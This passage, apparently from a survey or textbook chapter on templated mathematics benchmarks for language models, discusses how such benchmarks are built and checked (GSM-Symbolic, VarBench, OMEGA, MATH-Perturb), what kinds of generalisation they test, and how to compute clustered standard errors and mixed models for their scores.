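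Second, a reviewer may be tempted to soften or drop a valid question because the models found it so hard. This would raise the scores on the generated questions, so it could hide part of the drop from the original problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported, but it could not create one. The effect was probably small. Four of the 25 models answered more than 90% of the generated questions correctly, so there can have been few valid questions that all but one of the models got wrong. In describing the checks, Mirzadeh and colleagues do not say how many questions were sent back for review.

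A designer can reduce the first bias by also reviewing a random sample of the questions that the models did solve. The designer can also look at which models solve a question, not only how many. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely success on one question is related to success on others, to pick out fifty suspicious questions for an expert. The expert found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed in their revision of GSM8K and part of MMLU. Such a statistic can expose a wrong answer key even when many models agree with it, as long as those are the weaker models.

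### Templates drafted by a language model

People wrote the GSM-Symbolic templates, but a language model can write them too. GPT-4 wrote the templates for TemplateGSM, the training set presented in *TemplateMath Part I*. For *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a model to convert existing test problems into templates and had people correct the results.

In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the solver must find the total. The model returned the variable (the number of blue bolts), the problem text with a blank in place of that number, and a short function that halves the number of blue bolts and adds the two amounts. Experts then checked that the variables matched both the function's inputs and the blanks, and that the function gave the stored answer for the original numbers. If any check failed, the model tried again.

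Next, the model proposed a range for each variable, and hired workers judged whether it made sense. For the blue fibre, it proposed any whole number from 1 to 100, which was corrected to even numbers only so that the white fibre comes in whole bolts. Finally, the experts reviewed the functions again.

Workers and experts changed about 60% of the ranges and 15% of the functions. The changed functions had already given the right answer for the original numbers, which is good evidence that matching the base problem is a weak test. The work also turned up seven GSM8K test problems with wrong stored answers. A correct function cannot match a wrong stored answer, so the mismatch alerts the person checking.

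Even after these corrections, some instances were odd. In one base problem, Marisa gets $5 of pocket money a day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each, and saves the rest, which comes to $20 after five days. In a generated version, she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops at 52 cents each, and saves $4,970.40 over 76 days. In another base problem, Davos buys two shirts at $30 with a 40% discount. In a generated version, he buys 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59% discount and pays $277.16. The steps are the same, but the arithmetic is much harder. Llama 3 Instruct 8B set up the generated shirt problem correctly but calculated 59% of 676 as 401.24 instead of 398.84.

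All 15 models that Qian and colleagues tested on the mathematics problems did worse with the new numbers. GPT-4o fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, and Phi 3 Mini from 78.0% to 42.0%. Qian and colleagues took this as a sign of *contamination*, the presence of test problems or close copies in a model's training data. Rewording the original problems without changing the numbers did not consistently lower scores, so the models were not simply relying on the exact wording. But harder arithmetic would produce both results, and with number ranges this wide, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. GSM-Symbolic's narrower ranges and whole-number answers reduce this problem.

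### Formulas and solving programs

The answer rule can be a formula, as in the cook's problem, or a program that solves each instance from scratch. The two can give different answers. One problem from the first section asks for the smallest whole number *n* with ⌊*n*²/*a*²⌋ − ⌊*n*/*a*⌋² = 2. A program can try *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the equation holds. A designer who worked out a formula from a few larger values of *a* might arrive at *a*√3, rounded up, which is wrong when *a* is 2 or 3.

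| *a* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by trying each *n* | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| *a*√3, rounded up | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The formula is correct from *a* = 4 onwards. When *n* is at least *a* but less than 2*a*, the second term of the equation is 1, so the first must be 3, which happens once *n* reaches *a*√3, or about 1.73*a*. When *a* is 2 or 3, no whole number lies between *a*√3 and 2*a*, so the solver has to search beyond 2*a* using a different argument.

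A formula can be wrong for part of a range, so the designer needs a condition to exclude that part. A solving program gives the right answer across the whole range, but it does not show that the instances with *a* = 2 and *a* = 3 need different steps and so have a different structure. Running both and comparing the results is an easy way to find where the formula stops working.

In EngTrace, a program computes the answer and every intermediate quantity, and redraws the numbers until the situation is physically possible. The question and the model solution come from the same calculation, so their numbers always match. Programs also make it easy to put two structures into one template. In one EngTrace template, a mass hangs from two springs, and the program chooses at random whether they are in parallel or in series. Springs with stiffnesses of 2,000 and 3,000 newtons per metre have a joint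 stiffness of 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 in parallel, but (2,000 × 3,000)/(2,000 + 3,000) = 1,200 in series. Gull and colleagues treat such variety as a strength, whereas Mondorf and colleagues split such templates in two.

The form of the answer also affects the marking. GSM-Symbolic's answers are whole numbers, so a program can require an exact match. Answers with many decimals need a tolerance, and FinChain accepts any final answer within 5% of the correct one. Suppose the company in the tax template has a tax expense of $50,000 and owed $9,000 at the start of the year and $10,000 at the end, so it paid $49,000. A model that ignored the change in taxes owed would answer $50,000, which is about 2% too high but would still be marked correct. With the ranges that Mondorf and colleagues print, this shortcut would be marked correct for about 14% of the valid combinations of values. Their own tolerance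 of 1% reduces that to about 2%.

### Common faults and how often they occur

The faults that designers most often have to look for differ in how easily a program can find them.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranges or conditions exclude the base problem's own values | Natalia may sell only multiples of five clips, but the original number is 48 | Test the original values automatically |
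| Absurd quantities | Marisa gets $68 of pocket money a day | Read instances from both ends of each range |
| Ambiguous text | 110 shrimps in batches of 20, with no word on how long a half batch takes | Have several people solve an instance without seeing the answer |
| The answer does not follow the parameters | Natalia's total is always April's clips plus 24 | Change one number at a time and recompute the answer by hand |
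| The steps change within a range | A telephone call ends before the cheaper rate begins | Solve instances on both sides of any boundary in the text |

A program can help detect the fourth fault by varying one parameter and listing the answers. If the answer never changes, the rule may omit a quantity it should use. A person has to decide whether this is a fault, because some templates include an irrelevant quantity on purpose, like the number of small kiwis.

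Gull and colleagues measured how many faults different checks miss. All 150 templates passed their automated checks, which generated each template's questions 500 times and recomputed every printed calculation. Three language models then scored the templates for physical plausibility, correct mathematics and clarity. The models flagged 24 templates, and 34 of their 45 specific criticisms were correct. After revisions, 147 templates passed the models' review.

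Three human experts for each branch of engineering then checked the templates. Each solved one instance of every template by hand before seeing the program's solution. In the first round, at least one expert rejected 22 of the 150 templates (15%), and a majority rejected 15 of them. All 15 had passed the language models' screen, so about 10% of the templates it passed were faulty. The automated checks could not have found most of these faults, because a program that consistently applies the wrong physical law will still calculate correctly.

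To test the experts, Gull and colleagues slipped 20 templates with deliberate errors into the review, four for each branch. Each expert rejected all four in their own branch, for 60 rejections out of 60. All the errors were numerical, such as a wrong constant, unit conversion or sign, so this result does not show that the experts would notice missing information. In a later round, Gull and colleagues had to add missing information to the text of two templates. One expert then found that one of these templates described compressing organic compounds at temperatures above those at which they decompose. It took six rounds for all three experts in every branch to approve all of their templates.

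## What kind of generalisation does changing the numbers test?

A template can produce hundreds of problems that a model has never seen, but a new problem is much more demanding when it needs an unfamiliar method than when it only has new numbers. If a problem about pens has a new price, the model needs only a calculation that it may have practised many times.

### Four kinds of new problem

Suppose a model has been trained on problems from the pen template, with prices up to 95 cents and 2 to 12 pens. A tester could give it four kinds of new problem.

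| Kind | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Numbers within the familiar range | 11 pens at 85 cents, paid for with 1,000 cents, if this combination was not in the practice problems |
| Extrapolation | Numbers outside the familiar range | 240 pens at 385 cents, paid for with 100,000 cents |
| Combination | A familiar structure joined to another | The buyer shares the change equally among five children. How much does each child get? |
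| New method | Steps that no practice problem needed | Pens cost 7 or 10 cents. What is the largest whole number of cents that a buyer cannot spend exactly? (53) |

A fixed template can test interpolation and extrapolation because neither changes its text or answer rule. Testing combination or new methods usually requires a different text and rule, so the designer has to write another template. A template tests extrapolation only while the same steps still solve the problem. In the remainder problem, the steps that work for 2¹⁰ do not work for 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

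A tester must know which numbers a model was trained on to tell interpolation from extrapolation. Because ChatGPT's training data were unknown, *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) assumed that easy sums might have appeared in the data and that big numbers, decimals and long expressions probably had not. On the hard group, ChatGPT did best and the other models did poorly. But these problems are also harder for a person with pencil and paper, so the comparison cannot separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

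Researchers who train a model themselves know the range of numbers it trained on, but the range doesn't tell them how close the test problems are to the training problems. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) points out that after a random split of the data, most test problems have close neighbours in the training set, so a model can interpolate between those neighbours. One of its stricter tests, on pairs of numbers from 0 to 127, held out every pair in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95, which is a quarter of all the pairs. The pair 64 and 64 is in the middle of the range, but the model never trained on any pair close to it.

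### The DeepMind Mathematics Dataset

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) tested interpolation and extrapolation separately in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. To create the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset, they wrote programs that generated many types of school mathematics questions, including arithmetic, algebra and probability. They then trained neural networks on two million questions of each type.

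The interpolation tests had new questions of the same types as the training data. To limit repeats, Saxton and colleagues drew the numbers from sets so large that any particular test question had at most a one in 100 million chance of coming up in a single draw. With two million training draws, at most 2% of the test questions were expected to appear in the training data. The extrapolation tests used larger numbers, more numbers, more chained steps or, in probability questions, larger samples than the training data.

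The best network was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It answered 76% of the interpolation questions and 50% of the extrapolation questions correctly. These averages cover different sets of question types, so the 26-point gap is not purely the effect of leaving the familiar range.

On individual question types, the networks could round, add and subtract larger numbers than they had trained on, but they failed completely at adding longer lists of numbers. Unlike larger numbers, a longer list adds steps to the problem. However, the networks had no trouble comparing longer lists than they had seen in training.

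Networks also failed within the range they were trained on. The training data included sums of up to ten numbers, and the networks could add long lists of large numbers, but they answered 6 when asked to add seven ones. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. A tester who samples at random from a template's range could easily miss such a case.

### Splitting data by instance or by template

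Researchers who train a model on templated problems must choose which problems to hold out for testing. A *split by instance* divides each template's instances between the training and test data, so only the numbers in the test are new. A *split by template* puts all instances of a template in either the training or the test data, so the test templates are new to the model. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' query split for text-to-SQL is a split by template.

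Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether language models develop reasoning skills or only memorise templates. A split by instance can't settle the question, because a program that only memorises templates could do well on it. Much like the fill-in program for text-to-SQL, it would store the text and formula of each training template, then answer a question by putting the numbers into the formula from the template with the most similar text.

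A second template, Takings, differs from the pen template, here called Change, only in its question: "How much does the shop keep, in cents?" The answer to Takings is *n* × *p*. Both templates have the same 470 valid combinations of numbers.

| Split | Training data | Test data | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By instance | 376 instances of each template | The other 94 instances of each | 188 of 188 (100%) |
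| By template | All 470 instances of Change | All 470 instances of Takings | 10 of 470 (2%) |

In the split by template, the program has only the formula for change. The takings question looks very similar to the change question, so the program answers *c* − *n* × *p*. This is correct only when the change equals the cost, as when a buyer pays 200 cents for four pens at 25 cents each. A language model may work quite differently from this program, but a perfect score on a split by instance doesn't show that it does.

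A split by template tests generalisation to new structures only if the test templates differ in structure from the training templates. If the test template were the tank problem, which has the same formula as the pen problem, the program would score 100% again. The designer therefore has to compare the structures of the templates on each side of the split.

Unfamiliar wording can also cause a low score on a split by template. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) trained a network to explain in English the certificates that record whether a system meets its specification. Each of 12 kinds of certificate had four templates with different wording. When the network was trained on three and tested on the fourth, 82.4% of its explanations were sound, compared with 90.0% when training and test shared templates. The task was the same, so the new wording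 alone caused the 7.6-point drop.

### OMEGA

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides training and test sets for several kinds of generalisation in mathematics. Its 40 problem generators (an appendix lists 41) cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator fills in a template, and a program works out the answer.

They argue that training on a mixture of unrelated problems makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. If all the training problems come from a single template, training covers one well-defined strategy, and the tester can see how far that strategy generalises. For tests of combined skills, they trained models on each skill separately.

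OMEGA takes the names of its three tests from Margaret Boden's theory of creativity. *Exploratory* tests use harder problems of the same type, *compositional* tests combine two skills, and *transformative* tests need a new strategy.

| Test | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon, which has 12 sides |
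| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 |
| Transformative | How many words of length 5 can be made from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s? | How many words of length *n* can be made from *n* − 1 each of *a*, *b* and *c*? |

In the compositional example, the solver has to factorise the two polynomials into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), and then find their common factor, *x*² + 1.

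The transformative example is less obvious, because the two problems differ only in their letters and numbers. One can solve the training problem by adding up the arrangements with one, two or three *c*'s, which gives 130. In the test problem, the number of cases grows with *n*, so it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3. A designer who wrote both problems as one template would have changed the best method along with the numbers, without noticing.

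Exploratory tests are not always strict extrapolation, because each template has its own measure of complexity. For highest common factors, the measure is the size of the answer, so harder problems mainly have larger numbers. For mixed arithmetic, it is the number of operations, so harder problems have more steps and therefore a different structure.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each experiment used 1,000 training problems.

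In the exploratory tests, the model was trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and then tested on level 3. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points at level 3. On geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and by 8 at level 3. On highest common factors, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when the model was trained on levels 1 to 4.

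In the compositional tests, the model learned some single skills well. Its score on polygon rotation rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But scores on problems that needed two skills mostly rose by 6 points or less, and scores on problems combining common factors with polynomial roots did not improve. Some of this failure is unsurprising, because a model that usually fails at one part of a problem will rarely solve the whole, and practice raised accuracy on pattern-matching problems only from 6% to 22%.

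In the transformative tests, accuracy often stayed at 0%. It rose by 10 points on one group of problems, but the model was still using its old method, which happened to work on some easier versions. On matrix rank, practice raised accuracy by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a new approach.

Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy fell from near 100% on the easiest levels towards zero on the hardest. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, calculation fell from about 65% of the text at level 1 to under 40% at level 7, and guesses replaced it. The calculations it wrote out were more accurate at the higher levels. At least on this task, the failure to extrapolate came more from too little calculation than from wrong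 calculation.

### Combining familiar problems

A model may fail on a combined problem because it can't join the parts or because it makes mistakes on the parts themselves. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) accounted for the second cause. They chained pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one pair, the solver first finds that there are six female unicorns in Scotland, then uses 6 as the size of a locker in an unrelated problem.

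If a model solves a proportion *S*₁ of the first problems and *S*₂ of the second, and its mistakes are independent, it should solve *S*₁ × *S*₂ of the pairs. Two scores of 90% give an expected score of 81%. GPT-4o fell 1.1 points short of its expected score, GPT-4o mini 14.2 points, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model 37.3 points. Most models did about as well on the second problems with their new numbers as on the original GSM8K problems, so the new numbers were not the main cause of the shortfall. Hosseini and colleagues attribute it to distraction by the extra text and to poor reasoning on the second problem.

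Models can also learn to combine skills they practised separately. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) extended the OMEGA tests to programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing in a box. It practised six skills separately, such as handling a rotating box or gravity, and then solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of skills, compared with almost none before training. The researchers suggest that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code fairly directly, whereas combining mathematical skills may require a new idea.

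The other two tests gave results similar to those in mathematics. Accuracy was 70–85% on problems at the practised difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up, and below 10% on the hardest level. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly.

In another experiment, the same model learned to solve a type of robot-sorting puzzle that it had previously failed to solve in 128 attempts per problem. After training on 742 of these puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. This shows that training can teach a method the model could not use before. But the training and test puzzles were split by instance, so the score is little evidence of how the model would do on other types of puzzle.

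### Small edits that break the method

The rounding problem with *n*²/4 and *n*²/9 comes from MATH-Perturb, which directly tests whether a model switches methods when a small change to a problem requires it. Huang and colleagues took the original problems from the hardest in the MATH dataset, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. The simple edits mostly change numbers and keep the original method usable, while the hard edits make that method fail. Every edit changes the answer, so a model that repeats a memorised answer will be wrong.

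A second person checked each answer, and Huang and colleagues reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the stored one. They did not allow the models to run code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. The table gives accuracies in per cent for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
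| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Averaged over all 18 models, the simple edits lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the hard edits by 20. Six models did at least as well on the simple edits as on the originals. If a template's range accidentally includes numbers for which the original method no longer works, the tester may therefore see a large drop and mistakenly attribute it to the change in numbers alone.

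MetaMath's drop on the simple edits has a different explanation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After simple edits, which changed the numbers or other details, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems. This suggests that it had memorised the original training problems.

The 20-point drop on hard edits may partly reflect harder mathematics, which Huang and colleagues asked for in those edits, so it does not by itself show that models misapply old methods. They therefore read a sample of wrong answers. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three speak one after another, and each must sit next to the previous speaker. This holds for 20 of the 720 possible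 ordered selections, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues estimated that such carry-over from the original problems caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They based these figures on 20 errors, so the true shares could be quite different. The original rounding problem asked for all solutions, but the edited version asked only for the smallest. On the edited version, o1-mini found both solutions, 10 and 13, and sometimes gave both instead of only 10.

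They then showed models the original problem and its solution before the edited one. This helped nearly every model on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the large commercial models corrected 24–40% of their earlier errors, but they also failed many problems they had solved without the example. Most models gained less than five points overall. A worked example therefore helps when it has the same structure as the new problem, but it can mislead when the structure differs, even if the two problems are very similar.

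### Varying the structure itself

A designer can also write a program that generates new structures. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents each problem as a network of quantities linked by arithmetic relations. For example, if eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes, the network links the two prices. The program makes a random network, picks one quantity to ask about and writes the problem in words. The number of operations needed to reach the answer measures the problem's difficulty.

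GSM8K is a poor source for such a test because Zhou and colleagues count only 26 of its test problems that need exactly eight operations. Their program can generate any number of these problems. They tested 17 models and found that accuracy fell along a smooth curve as the number of operations rose. Because the structures change along with the numbers, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the structure or the numbers caused the failure.

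### Training on some templates and testing on others

Several studies from 2026 do more than divide problems into familiar and unfamiliar. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems and tested it on versions that share less and less with the originals. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct solutions. Because stronger training usually improves both memory and transfer, they made the comparison at a point where each model solved about 70% of the training problems. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

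| Test problem | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problem itself | 26 | 69 | 71 |
| Same problem, solved in another programming language | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| Same solution, completely new story | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Different problem, same type of algorithm | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Different problem, chosen without regard to type | 22 | 20 | 34 |

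Supervised fine-tuning brought no gain once the story changed, even though the same solution still worked. Reinforcement learning carried over better, but its gain was no larger on new problems that used the same type of algorithm (8 points) than on those that did not (12 points). Some of the gain therefore probably came from general skill rather than knowledge of a particular kind of problem.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes an extreme case of this, in which earlier researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem and the model improved on other problems from the same dataset. One problem can't teach the structures of the others, so improvement on unseen templates is weak evidence that a model has learned about structure, unless researchers also measure how much it improves with unrelated practice.

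The templates left out of training may also differ in difficulty. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) tested a model on MedAgentBench, which has ten task templates, after training that included "rehearsal" on only four of them. Scores on the other six rose by 13.9 to 44.4 points. Of the four rehearsed templates, the two for reading information gained 80.5 and 58.2 points, but the two for writing information, which were the hardest, gained only 1.4 and 6.9. A template's difficulty therefore mattered at least as much as whether the model had rehearsed it.

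Test results are easier to interpret when a study reports how new each test template is. *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether models follow required procedures when they use software tools, trained models on 15 simplified templates and sorted its 12 test templates by how they related to the training ones. Four were longer versions of training templates. One needed tools and steps that no training template had. The other seven shared parts, such as branches and loops, with the training templates.

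A single average score can hide these distinctions. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) examined a test that gives symbols new meanings each time but uses a narrow range of structures. Two networks scored over 99% on some categories of question, but only 74.0% and 48.9% on questions built around one rule. The four easiest categories made up 74.2% of the test, so they largely determined the overall score.

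A tester can compare familiar and unfamiliar templates without training the model. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, gave models one wrong answer from an imaginary pupil and asked them to predict the pupil's answer to another problem. For example, a pupil who thinks that √(*a*² + *b*²) equals *a* + *b* works out √(8² + 25) as 13. Asked for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the same pupil would say 11. The library has 498 templates for 101 such mistakes. The models could often predict the pupil's answer when only the numbers changed, but their accuracy was 10 to 21 points lower when the second problem came from a different template.

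## How should scores on many versions of one problem be computed?

Fifty versions of one problem give less information about a model than fifty separate problems. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions, but a model that cannot solve the cook's shrimp problem may fail all 50 versions of it, and those failures are little more evidence than a single failure. A tester has to account for this when estimating a score's uncertainty. The tester must also decide how much credit a model gets for solving 49 of 50 versions, and published benchmarks use rules that give very different scores for the same answers.

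### Drawing a template, then its numbers

In a two-stage model of such data, the designer draws *k* templates at random from a large population of possible templates, then draws *m* sets of numbers for each, which makes *km* instances. The symbol *q* now means the language model's chance of solving a random instance of one template, and *Q* is the average of *q* over the whole population of templates. The share of correct answers in the test estimates *Q*.

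The variance of a single result, *V* = *Q*(1 − *Q*), again has two parts: *W*, the average of *q*(1 − *q*), and *B*, the variance of *q* between templates. The correlation between two instances of one template is

ρ = *B* / *V*.

This holds because a model solves both instances with probability *q*², and the average of *q*² exceeds *Q*² by *B*. Model S, which failed every problem with a division and solved all the others, has a correlation of 1. Model N, which made arithmetic mistakes equally often on every problem, has a correlation of 0.

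The variance of the overall score follows in three steps. The average over *m* instances of one template has variance *B* + *W*/*m*, because more instances reduce only the part that depends on the numbers. Averaging over *k* independent templates divides this by *k*. Substituting *B* = ρ*V* and *W* = (1 − ρ)*V* then gives

variance of the score = (*V* / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance the score would have if the *km* questions were unrelated. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance is because instances share templates. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is the square root of the variance.

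For a model with an accuracy of 80%, *V* is 0.16. If the correlation is 0.5, 100 templates of 50 instances each give a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The standard error is then 2.9 points. Treating the 5,000 questions as independent would give 0.6 points.

| Templates | Instances of each | Questions | Design effect | Standard error if questions were unrelated | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
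| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With 100 templates, going from 10 to 50 instances per template makes the test five times as long but lowers the standard error by only 0.1 points. Even unlimited instances would leave a standard error of 2.8 points. Spreading 5,000 questions over 500 templates instead lowers the error to 1.3 points. The 5,000 questions in the 100-template test give as much information about *Q* as 196 unrelated questions (5,000 divided by 25.5).

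### Claims about templates in general and comparisons on the same templates

The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about templates in general, such as "this model solves 80% of problems of this kind". Such a claim covers templates that nobody has written, so the choice of templates is part of the uncertainty. The base problems in GSM-Symbolic are a random sample of GSM8K, so the standard error describes how well the score represents problems like those in GSM8K, not all of school arithmetic.

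Sometimes the templates in the test are the only ones that matter. A shop might use a model for exactly 100 kinds of calculation and write one template for each. Differences between templates then add no uncertainty, because the score doesn't need to generalise to other templates. Only *W* contributes to the standard error, which is 0.4 points with 50 instances of each template.

Testing two models on the same templates also removes much of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because a template that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose both models have an accuracy of about 80% and a within-template correlation of 0.5, as above. If each model were tested on a different set of 100 templates, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 4.0 points. If both are tested on the same 100 templates and their template accuracies have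 a correlation of 0.9, subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's on each template cancels most of the shared difficulty, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. If the correlation between the models' template accuracies is 0.5, it falls only to 2.9 points.

The same subtraction works for one model tested on the original problems and on versions with new numbers. It does not remove differences between templates in how much the new numbers affect the score. If new numbers lower a model's score by 20 points on one template in ten and don't change it on the rest, the average loss is 2 points. With 100 templates, that average has a standard error of 0.6 points however many instances of each template the tester uses, because another sample of templates might include more or fewer of the sensitive ones.

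Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. To notice a given difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / (difference to detect)²

independent questions. In Miller's example the difference is 3 points and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the answer is 969. That figure rests on a slip. Miller says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formulas in the same paper cut it by half, to 1/12, which brings the number down to 727. In a templated benchmark, the independent units are the templates. The two models in the example above, whose template accuracies have a correlation of 0.9, need 168 templates with 50 instances each. With a correlation of 0.5 they need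 726, far more than most templated benchmarks have.

### Clustered standard errors and resampling

A tester does not know *B* or *W* in advance but can estimate the uncertainty from the results. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences that accounts for similar results on questions in the same group. In a templated benchmark, each template is a group. For each template, the tester finds the difference between the number of correct answers and the number expected from the overall score. The tester then squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the total number of questions to get the standard error.

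Suppose a model is tested on ten instances of each of four templates and solves 10, 10, 8 and 4 of them. It gets 32 of 40 right, or 80%, so the expected number for each template is 8. The differences from 8 are 2, 2, 0 and −4, and their squares add up to 24. The square root of 24 is 4.9, and dividing by 40 gives a standard error of 12.2 percentage points. The usual formula for 40 unrelated questions gives 6.3 points.

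When every template has the same number of instances, a simpler method gives nearly the same result. The tester computes one accuracy for each template and treats these accuracies as the data. In this example they are 100%, 100%, 80% and 40%, and the ordinary standard error of their average is 14.1 points. The clustered formula gives a slightly smaller number because it divides by the number of templates, while the ordinary formula divides by one fewer. The gap is noticeable with four templates but negligible with 100.

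Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three conventional datasets whose questions come in groups.

| Dataset | Questions | Groups | Standard error if questions were unrelated | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages of text) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages of text) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
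| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

In MGSM, each group is one problem translated into ten languages. The design-effect formula implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations, since (1.62/0.86)² and 1 + 9 × 0.28 are both about 3.5. Translations of a problem share its structure and numbers, yet models quite often solve one and fail another.

Resampling gives the same kind of estimate without a formula. The tester draws 100 templates from the 100 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, takes all the instances of each one drawn, and computes the score. After several thousand draws, the spread of the scores estimates the standard error. Redrawing individual questions instead would give the misleading 0.6 points, because it treats instances of the same template as unrelated. Miller makes this point about the default resampling in some evaluation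 software.

The methods are old, and testers now have software for them. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles paired and clustered comparisons and reads the output of common testing programs. Re-analyses of GSM-Symbolic have used tools of this kind.

### Mixed models and the choice of test items

Psychologists faced the same problem half a century earlier. Suppose a researcher times thirty people as they read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and finds that the verbs take longer. The researcher averages over the words for each person and shows that the difference holds across people. Another thirty people would probably show it too, but it may exist only because a few of the verbs were unusual. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) credit Herbert Clark with bringing this mistake to light in 1973. Clark called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" because the analysis treats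 the words as "fixed", meaning the only ones of interest, while the conclusion is about nouns and verbs in general. Baayen and colleagues argue that researchers should treat words as a random sample, just as they treat people, because a language has far too many possible words and sentences for a study to list them all.

*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) reports computer simulations of such experiments. They show that a test that makes this mistake, by allowing for variation among people only or among words only, can in extreme cases report a nonexistent effect at least ten times as often as intended. Templates in a benchmark correspond to words in these experiments, so drawing new numbers for the same templates is like recruiting more readers for the same forty words. The result becomes more precise but provides no more information about other templates.

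*Mixed models* build this into the analysis. They treat some influences as fixed, such as whether a problem has its original numbers, and others as random draws from a population, such as the difficulty of each template. For right-or-wrong answers, a simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × (1 if the numbers are new, 0 if they are original) + *u*,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *u* is a template's own effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. If *a* is 1.39, the odds for a typical template are 4 to 1, or 80%. A hard template with *u* = −1.39 then has a success rate of 50%, and an easy one with *u* = 1.39 has 94%. If *b* is −0.3, new numbers lower these rates to 75%, 43% and 92%. The same change in log-odds thus costs a typical template five points and an easy one only two.

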